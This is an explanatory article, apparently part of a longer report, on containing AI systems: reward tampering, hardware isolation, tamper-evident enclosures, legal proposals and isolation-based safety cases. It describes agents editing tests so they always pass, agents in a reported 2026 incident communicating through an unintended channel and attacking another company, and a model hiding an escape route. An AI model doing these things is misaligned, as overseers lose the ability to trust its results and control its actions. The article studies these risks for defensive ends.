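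Independent checking works best when an answer is hard to find but easy to verify. For example, anyone can confirm the factors of a large number by multiplying them. Yampolskiy suggested asking only "safe questions", which people could answer without the AI system if they had enough time and money. People could then check the system's answers, but doing so might be slow and expensive.

Suppose an engineer needs four hours to write a bug fix but only one to review the agent's version, so the agent saves three hours. If the engineer also has to look for a flaw that the agent may have hidden on purpose, the review might take five hours, and writing the fix by hand would be quicker. Ordinary tests can't replace this review, because they can show that the bug is fixed but not that the agent added nothing else.

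A second AI system could do the checking more cheaply. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). But the two models may overlook the same flaws, as separately written programs often do.

Another approach is to limit what the AI system knows about its readers. Babcock and colleagues suggest withholding books on psychology and negotiation, along with personal details about the researchers, and preventing the system from accumulating knowledge about them across runs. This conflicts with another safety method, teaching an AI system what people value, because that knowledge could also help it manipulate them.

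Competition makes all of these drawbacks harder to accept. Babcock and colleagues expect that a developer using the strictest measures would fall behind its rivals, and warn that researchers may disable a protection that gets in their way. Even the much milder measures OpenAI used to tighten isolation in 2026 took substantial engineering work and caused significant costs and delays, according to Help Net Security.

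### The training signal

In reinforcement learning, a model receives a score, called a reward, for each attempt at a task, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A program computes the reward from evidence about the attempt. If o is the evidence and R is the scoring rule, then

reward = R(o).

A hardware barrier can stop the AI system from changing R or the stored rewards, but it can't ensure that o is accurate, because the system's own work produces much of the evidence.

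Suppose the company trains its agent on a program with ten bugs. The company has one test for each bug and gives the agent a point for every test that passes. The tests run on the agent's machine, and a data diode carries the results to a separate computer that calculates the reward.

| What the agent does | Bugs fixed | Tests reported as passed | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs most of the program | 8 | 8 | 8 |
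| Edits the tests so that they always pass | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The scoring computer works correctly both times, and nobody has tampered with it. Training still favours the agent that fixed nothing.

The company could move the tests to the protected computer too. An agent that learned which inputs the tests use could still write a program that handles only those inputs correctly. Secret tests that change often would make this harder. But the evidence always has to depend on the agent's work, because the agent would learn nothing from a reward that stayed the same whatever it did.

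Ring and Orseau studied an extreme version of the problem in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They gave idealised agents a "delusion box" that let them alter their own observations. An agent that maximises reward has a reason to use the box, since the box can produce the observations that earn the highest reward. Of the four kinds of agent they analysed, only the one that seeks knowledge behaved entirely as intended, because it gains nothing from observations it has made up.

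In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering with the reward function, R in this example, from tampering with its input, o. A barrier helps mainly against the first. For the second, they consider basing rewards on the agent's beliefs about what really happened rather than on raw observations. An agent that had edited the tests would then gain nothing from the false report if it still believed the bugs were there. This changes how the agent learns, and it depends on those beliefs being accessible and accurate.

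OpenAI's training guidelines from September 2026 deal with the same problem mostly outside the hardware. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they call for people and AI agents to clean up the training data, and for graders to penalise attempts to exploit the test environment. Under the guidelines, automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to hide its plans. The guidelines also recommend storing records of agents' activity where nobody can change them. That would preserve the edited tests as evidence for an investigator but would not correct the reward.

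### People who can open the machine

People can change a hardware barrier, even though programs on the AI system's side can't. *Guillotine* requires five of seven administrators to agree before they relax a model's isolation, but a technician can open the case and connect a wireless card without their approval.

Some people might do this deliberately. Babcock and colleagues mention an employee who releases an AI system for ideological reasons, and spies drawn to a laboratory with a working prototype. Mickens and colleagues add the example of a technician whom the AI system has deceived. They want inspectors to look for new hardware as well as changes to existing parts, because a model might persuade someone to install extra equipment that helps it improve itself.

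A tamper-resistant enclosure makes a machine hard to open, and a tamper-evident one shows that somebody has opened it. The simplest tamper evidence is a numbered seal that breaks. A stronger enclosure wraps the circuits in an electrically monitored mesh of fine wires, and the device can erase its keys if someone drills through the mesh. Mickens and colleagues also cite sensors that measure a circuit's impedance (its opposition to alternating current), which can change when somebody alters the hardware.

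A seal helps only if someone looks at it and knows which number it should have. If inspectors come every three months, a change made at a random time goes unnoticed for about six weeks on average. The technician who maintains the machine should not also inspect it.

Tamper seals don't protect against a supplier who altered a part before delivery. Attestation can confirm which software a machine loaded, but only if the chip is genuine. Buyers can compare the firmware with a trusted copy, keep a record of everyone who handled the equipment, and X-ray or dismantle a sample of the boards.

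Sampling is much better at finding widespread tampering than a single altered part. Suppose a company buys 1,000 boards and examines 50 at random. If a supplier has altered ten, the company has about a 40% chance of finding at least one. If the supplier has altered only one, the chance is 5%. A careful attacker would alter only one, which might be enough if that board ends up in the supervisor. The company can improve its odds by choosing the supervisor's boards only after delivery and examining every one of them.

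### Guillotine's legal proposals

Mickens and colleagues want the law to specify how a *Guillotine* system must work and to require potentially dangerous models to run on one. Regulators could read a model's source code to see whether it uses only the permitted ports, and could request an attestation from a running system. Inspectors would also check the enclosures in person. Mickens and colleagues compare these checks to inspections under nuclear weapons treaties and to audits of the organisations that issue website certificates.

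In return, a "safe harbor" clause would reduce a company's legal liability if it followed best practice and its model still caused harm. This would give companies a reason to accept the extra cost, but it could also discourage them from doing more than the law requires, so regulators would have to update the requirements as models improve.

A remote attestation covers only the machine that produces it. If a company secretly ran a second copy of the model on ordinary servers, the official system would still pass the attestation check. It also seems too early to require this particular design, because nobody has built it. A law could instead specify what the hardware must do, such as prevent the model from reaching the supervisor's memory.

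No law in force in the European Union or the United States appears to require hardware isolation of AI systems. OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework in May to explain how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the voluntary code of practice under the EU's AI Act. The California act requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that covers how they protect unreleased model weights, but lets them choose the method. The AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the riskiest general-purpose models and their physical infrastructure, but doesn't prescribe hardware either.

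California's law could still require a company to use isolation if it promised to do so in its framework. The company could later drop the promise if it published the change and its reasons.

### A safety case built on isolation

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context. Safety-critical industries used such arguments long before AI developers considered them. Clymer and colleagues adapted the idea to AI in 2024, proposing that developers argue that the chance of a catastrophe during a fixed period is below a threshold, such as 0.1%.

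Their isolation argument has two premises:

1. The AI system can affect the world only through a small number of intended channels.
2. It can't cause an unacceptable outcome by acting through those channels.

Engineers can support the first premise with most of the methods used to build barriers, such as inspecting the cables, proving properties of the kernel and measuring covert channels. The model's weights must also be secure, since the argument doesn't apply to a stolen copy running elsewhere.

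The second premise depends on what the AI system can do. Clymer and colleagues suggest that a red team, a group that plays the attacker, list the ways the system and its users could cause harm through the permitted channels. The team assumes that the system and its users will choose the best strategy available. It then tests the system on tasks it would have to be able to do to carry out those strategies. Developers train the system specifically on these tasks, so that failure is good evidence that it can't do them, not just that it won't. The developers also have to argue that the team's list is about as good as one the system or its users could produce.

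Both premises failed in OpenAI's July 2026 incident. The agents broke the first by sending messages to one another through the package service, an unintended channel. Their permitted access to the same service let them attack another company, which broke the second.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 28, 2026, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that matching the rigor of those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard. The guidelines cover only this kind of training, according to The Indian Express, so a model that passed could still need a separate safety argument before anyone used it. They recommend testing every service a model can reach during training, including stored copies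 of web pages. Such testing might have exposed the weak package service earlier. The commentator thezvi was unsure whether the proposal would be enough but thought carrying it out fully would be a large improvement.

OpenAI published the guidelines soon after another isolation failure. Earlier that month, an agent had found a gap in the company's internet restrictions and sent a query to a public chatbot. OpenAI had already tightened its network controls in August.

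### The second premise as models improve

Parts of the first premise can remain true as AI advances, because even a more capable model cannot send data over a cable that isn't there. The second premise gets harder to defend, because a permitted message can do more when the model writing it is better at persuasion, programming or biology.

Clymer and colleagues consider isolation practical and potentially very strong, but they rate its suitability for very powerful systems as weak in one place and moderate in another. They give these ratings because isolation makes a system less useful. They say an isolated AI system couldn't automate half of all cognitive tasks, since most such tasks require interaction with the world.

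Clymer and colleagues also doubt that a red team can keep up with a system whose work is better than any human's, which might find strategies the team has not considered. But the team knows about secret countermeasures, can try an attack many times, and can use its own AI systems. The confined system may also be unable to use much of its computing power to plan an escape, though Clymer and colleagues are unsure how much that helps.

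Tests can miss failures long before models reach that level. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work on a task for a long time. When staff began using it, it failed in ways that earlier evaluations had not captured, and OpenAI paused access. A persistent model has more opportunities to take unwanted actions, so a short test is weak evidence of how it will behave on a long task.

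By November, OpenAI had stopped treating isolation as sufficient, and *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. The company now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access, and it combines isolation with monitoring and with evidence about how the models behave. OpenAI also uses models to attack its own defences, which partly answers the worry that human testers will fall behind. But a model could leave an escape route unreported so that it can use it later, so a failed attack is convincing evidence that the defences work only if there is good reason to think the model tried its best.

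Monitoring faces a similar difficulty. In a proposal reported in December, OpenAI said that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. It suggested that before a model passes the first of several agreed capability limits, its developers should have to show that they can still monitor it. The proposal leaves open who would enforce this.

Developers can't establish the second premise just by sampling ordinary output. Suppose an AI system produces a million answers during the period the safety case covers, and the acceptable chance of a catastrophe is 0.1%. The average chance that an answer causes one must be no more than about one in a billion. To be 95% confident of that from tests alone, developers would need about three billion harmless answers in a row, and the tests would have to resemble real use. A system that produces only 100 answers would need about 300,000 harmless test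 answers. That is still a lot of testing, but experts could check each of the 100 answers before anybody acts on it.
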